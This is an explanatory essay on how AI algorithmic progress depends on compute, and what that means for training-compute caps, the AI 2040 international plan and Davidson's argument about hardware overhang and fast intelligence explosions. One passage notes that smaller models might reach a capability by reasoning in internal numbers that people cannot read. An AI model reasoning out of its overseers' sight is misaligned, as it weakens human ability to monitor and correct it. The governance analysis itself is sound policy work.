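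The two results come from the same behaviour. Compute became cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a larger share of their research budgets on it, as they would if compute could replace labour. But frontier-size experiments became more expensive. If those experiments are what matter, companies spent more on them because they had no good substitute.

The second version would be consistent with important discoveries needing large runs, but the data can't show which version is right. The estimate applies one reported ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, to every company and year. If that ratio changed over time, the frontier-size result could be badly wrong.

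Expert estimates also differ. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that cutting compute to a fifth would slow research by about 2x with human researchers and 3.5x with automated ones. Automated research would presumably slow more because the researchers themselves run on the same chips. If research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power, his estimates imply exponents of about 0.43 and 0.78, while the AI 2027 interviews imply only 0.22. Neither source separates the effect of running fewer experiments from that of running smaller ones.

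*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the case where labour is not a constraint. It forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of tasks, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. In the model, once growth rates settle, algorithmic efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. Training compute also contributes to growth in the time horizon. If both kinds of compute then grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

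They applied this to OpenAI's projected spending, which implies that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The forecast starts from a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months. If AI systems' own research made it double faster, these dates would come sooner.

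Whitfill and colleagues checked part of their model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of time horizon rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, at a similar slope in both. This check covers how training compute affects capability, but not whether experiment compute determines the pace of research. Both families are modern Transformers, so an undiscovered design could still have a steeper slope. The model can't represent such a design, because it treats each improvement as multiplying training compute by a factor that doesn't change with scale. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that a software intelligence explosion won't happen.

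### A cap on training runs

If algorithms improved more slowly, a legal cap on training compute would stay effective for longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Tillman discusses, proposes limiting each training run to 10²⁴ FLOP. It also proposes restricting research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

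The cap is about a hundredth the size of today's largest runs. If efficiency under the cap improved 3x a year, a run at the limit would match today's largest runs in a little over four years. At 1.5x a year, roughly the pace of pretraining progress in small models, it would take more than eleven years. Tillman concludes that a cap would be more effective than its supporters had thought, and that there is less need to ban research alongside it.

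The calculation leaves out several ways around a cap. Developers could still use methods already found in larger runs and distil existing large models. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue would also have been possible under a GPT-2-sized limit. A cap would give researchers a strong reason to look for more methods of that kind.

Developers could also let a model use more compute after training. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* considers two dangers. The model may become more capable when it answers, or it may generate better text for training its successor, which can then do the same. On the first danger, MIRI concludes that the evidence does not suggest training compute thresholds would fail completely. But a cap based only on pretraining would miss a growing share of what determines a model's abilities.

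The most serious risk is a new kind of algorithm that learns far more efficiently. The proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP equals Davidson and Houlden's estimate for a lifetime of human learning, so an algorithm as efficient as the brain might be trainable within it. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that sudden architectural advances that work far below frontier scale have been rare. That is a reasonable argument that the probability is low in any one year, but a treaty might have to last for decades, and the risk would add up over that time.

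### Holding research back while compute grows

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends almost the opposite policy. It describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

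In the plan, the two countries put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. Companies must publish their research, and a consortium of countries decides which methods they may use. Training runs grow from about 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. Regulators try to make compute, rather than algorithms, the main source of improvement, because a hidden project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre.

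Tillman doubts that research could be restrained for long under these conditions. Suppose nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a very bad version of it, with only a tenth of its full advantage, might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM. As training runs grow, improvements like this become harder to miss. Chinchilla scaling offers some support. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that researchers found it soon after training runs became large enough for it to matter much, but he also notes that finding it took an expensive set of large runs.

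That expense gives regulators some control. If an idea helps only at large scale, someone has to test it at that scale to see the benefit, and the plan puts inspectors where people could run such tests. An improvement that shows up on a few chips would be much harder to police. Tillman's argument is therefore stronger against a ban on ideas than against limits on large experiments. Regulators would still have to distinguish forbidden research from the comparisons that companies run whenever they prepare a larger model.

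Under the plan, governments can also ban an improvement after it is discovered. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, quotes an example that the scenario places in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on the job from small amounts of data. Because research is public, everyone soon knows about it. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries ban it.

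The critic objected that the plan leaves such disputes to be settled by bargaining power, which might deter countries from signing. A member of the scenario's team replied that they chose to leave this open and that the arrangement would still improve on the status quo.

One proposal, in a footnote to the scenario, is to steer companies towards algorithms that depend on scale, because these are less useful to a hidden project with few chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that countries might hide about 1.5% of existing chips. He also expects that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous models on academic hardware, so the agreement can't last forever. If efficiency improves more slowly in small runs than in large ones, that point would come later. The compute needed would fall a thousandfold in about 6 years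 if efficiency improved 3x a year, and in about 17 years at 1.5x.

Scale-dependent algorithms are much more dangerous if a government with large data centres breaks the agreement. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calculates that total compute in the plan would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. From this, Davidson concludes that an explosion would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. One that would otherwise have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033, or about a day in 2040.

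A government that broke the agreement could also start using every published method that the consortium had banned. If the gains from those methods rise with training compute, the advantage from breaking the agreement would grow even if all research stopped. The plan's main defence is each side's threat to destroy the other's data centres if the other breaks the rules. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat quickly enough, because it would also lose its own data centres and much of its economy.

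Davidson leans towards stopping hardware growth first and letting software improve slowly. If larger runs open new improvements, this would also slow software progress, and it would avoid building up hardware that could power a sudden explosion in AI capabilities. But new algorithms could leak to hidden projects, and smaller models might reach a given capability by reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read, where larger models could reach it by reasoning in readable text. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but he argues that stopping hardware first is easier to reverse. Governments could allow more data centres later if software progress proved too dangerous, whereas they would struggle to destroy ones that companies had already built.
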